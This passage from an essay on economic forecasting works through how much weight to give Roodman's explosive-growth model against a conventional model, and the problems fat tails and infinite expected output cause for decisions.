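If the explosive model still gave a 50% chance of explosion by 2047, her forecast would fall from 5% to 1.4%. It should fall even lower than that, because less time would remain and the economy would be smaller than the model had predicted.

The speed depends on how surprised the explosive model is. The next table keeps the conventional model's likelihood at 40% per decade.

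| Explosive model's likelihood for each slow decade | Its weight after one decade | Its weight after two |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.3% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 4% | 1.1% | 0.1% |

A decade of fast growth would change the weights even more. If growth averaged 7%, and that had a 20% chance under the explosive model and a 1% chance under the conventional one, the explosive model's weight would rise from 10% to 69%.

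Growth in the 2020s is turning out to be slow. The World Bank's *Most of the developing world is turning into a development-free zone* forecast average growth of 2.5% for the decade, the lowest since the 1960s, and the Bank later put growth in 2025 at 2.7%. (Its figures give less weight to poorer, faster-growing countries than Roodman's do.) But a forecaster who chose her 10% after seeing that growth had been slow since 1990 has already used that evidence and shouldn't count it again.

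She also shouldn't treat two slow decades as independent if whatever slowed the first is likely to slow the second. The weights in the table's second column are calculated as if the decades were independent, so they probably fall too fast.

Some versions of the explosive model would remain credible after any number of slow decades. Suppose she splits her 10% equally between Roodman's model as written and a version in which growth stays at 3% until machines can replace workers. The second version predicts slow growth for now, so it gives the decade the same 40% chance as the conventional model. After the update, Roodman's original has a weight of 1.3%, while the delayed version has 5.2%, slightly more than before. The delayed version gives no date for the explosion, and slow growth can't count against it, so she would have to test it on other evidence, such as which jobs machines can do.

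### Fat tails and expected output

The random shocks in Roodman's model give it a fat upper tail, so enormous values of future output are far more likely than they would be under a bell curve. Expected output is the average of all possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, so it is infinite in any model that gives infinite output any chance. It is also infinite in any mixture that includes such a model, even with a weight of one in a million. Roodman argues that adding a little of his model to a conventional forecast should therefore make people take extreme outcomes more seriously.

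A model with very little weight can dominate expected growth even when its forecast is finite. Suppose a forecaster gives 99.9% weight to a conventional model that predicts output will grow tenfold by 2100, and 0.1% to another that predicts it will grow a millionfold. Expected growth is then about 1,010-fold, and nearly all of it comes from the second model.

Someone who chose policies by expected output alone would let an untested model determine the choice. Anyone can write an equation in which some policy makes output infinite, and a person who gave that equation any weight would have to support the policy. If they also gave some weight to an equation in which the same policy destroys the economy, expected value would give no usable answer.

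The result also comes from the infinity in Roodman's model, although real output would have to stop at some finite level. If an explosion has a 5% chance of happening and would stop at a million times today's output, it adds 50,000 times today's output to the expected value. If it would stop at a trillion times, it adds 50 billion times. The expected value therefore depends mostly on a guess about the ceiling, and the twelve thousand years of growth data don't support that guess.

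Part of the problem disappears if extra output matters less to people who are already rich. Suppose each doubling of output is equally valuable. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings and a millionfold increase is about 20, so a 95% chance of the first and a 5% chance of the second average 4.2 doublings. Replacing the millionfold increase with a trillionfold one raises the average only to 5.1, so the unlikely explosion still matters but no longer dominates the result.

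Another remedy is to exclude extreme growth rates. *The Social Cost of Carbon*, a set of projections for climate policy, limits how fast any country's income per person can grow in its simulations. The limits come from past data and a survey of experts, whose answers implied bounds of −0.88% and 5.1% a year. The limits affect less than 1% of the simulated values at each end. This keeps a few extreme simulations from dominating an average, but it also rules out explosive growth in advance. A forecaster in 1700 who limited future growth to past rates would have ruled out the industrial revolution.

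### Widening a range or setting a date

A forecaster can use the long record to make her forecast less certain without predicting a particular year. Suppose that, under a conventional model, output grows by an average of 2.5% a year from 2019 to 2047, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Output would then have an even chance of at least doubling and a 5% chance of ending up more than 3.1 times as large. If she gives the explosive model a 10% weight, the median rises only to about 2.1 times, but the forecast now includes a 5% chance of an explosion. The top of her 90% range therefore rises from 3.1 times to the physical limit of the economy's output.

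The same mixture gives her no reason to plan for an explosion in 2047, the median date from a model she thinks is probably wrong. She gives the explosive model a weight of 10% and gives no weight to any other route to an explosion, so her probability of an explosion by any year, however distant, is at most 10%.

Widening the range also requires less evidence than predicting a date. It requires only that growth has changed greatly before and might do so again, which is true whether past growth accelerated smoothly or went through a few separate modes. A predicted date depends on the shape of the curve, the early data and the starting growth rate. Changing the starting growth rate alone moved Davidson's estimate by 40 years.

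In Cold Takes, Karnofsky mostly uses the record in the more modest way, to answer people who demand very strong evidence for any forecast of transformative AI this century because such AI would break a long pattern of constant growth. He argues that either reading of history shows that growth has not always been constant and that an explosion is plausible, though he thinks his case would be somewhat weaker if growth came in separate modes.

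A pension fund that accepts this might check whether it could still pay its members if growth were far faster or slower than usual, which doesn't require predicting the year growth will change. But a company that borrows now and plans to repay the debt with income from a boom in the 2040s needs the boom to come before the debt is due.
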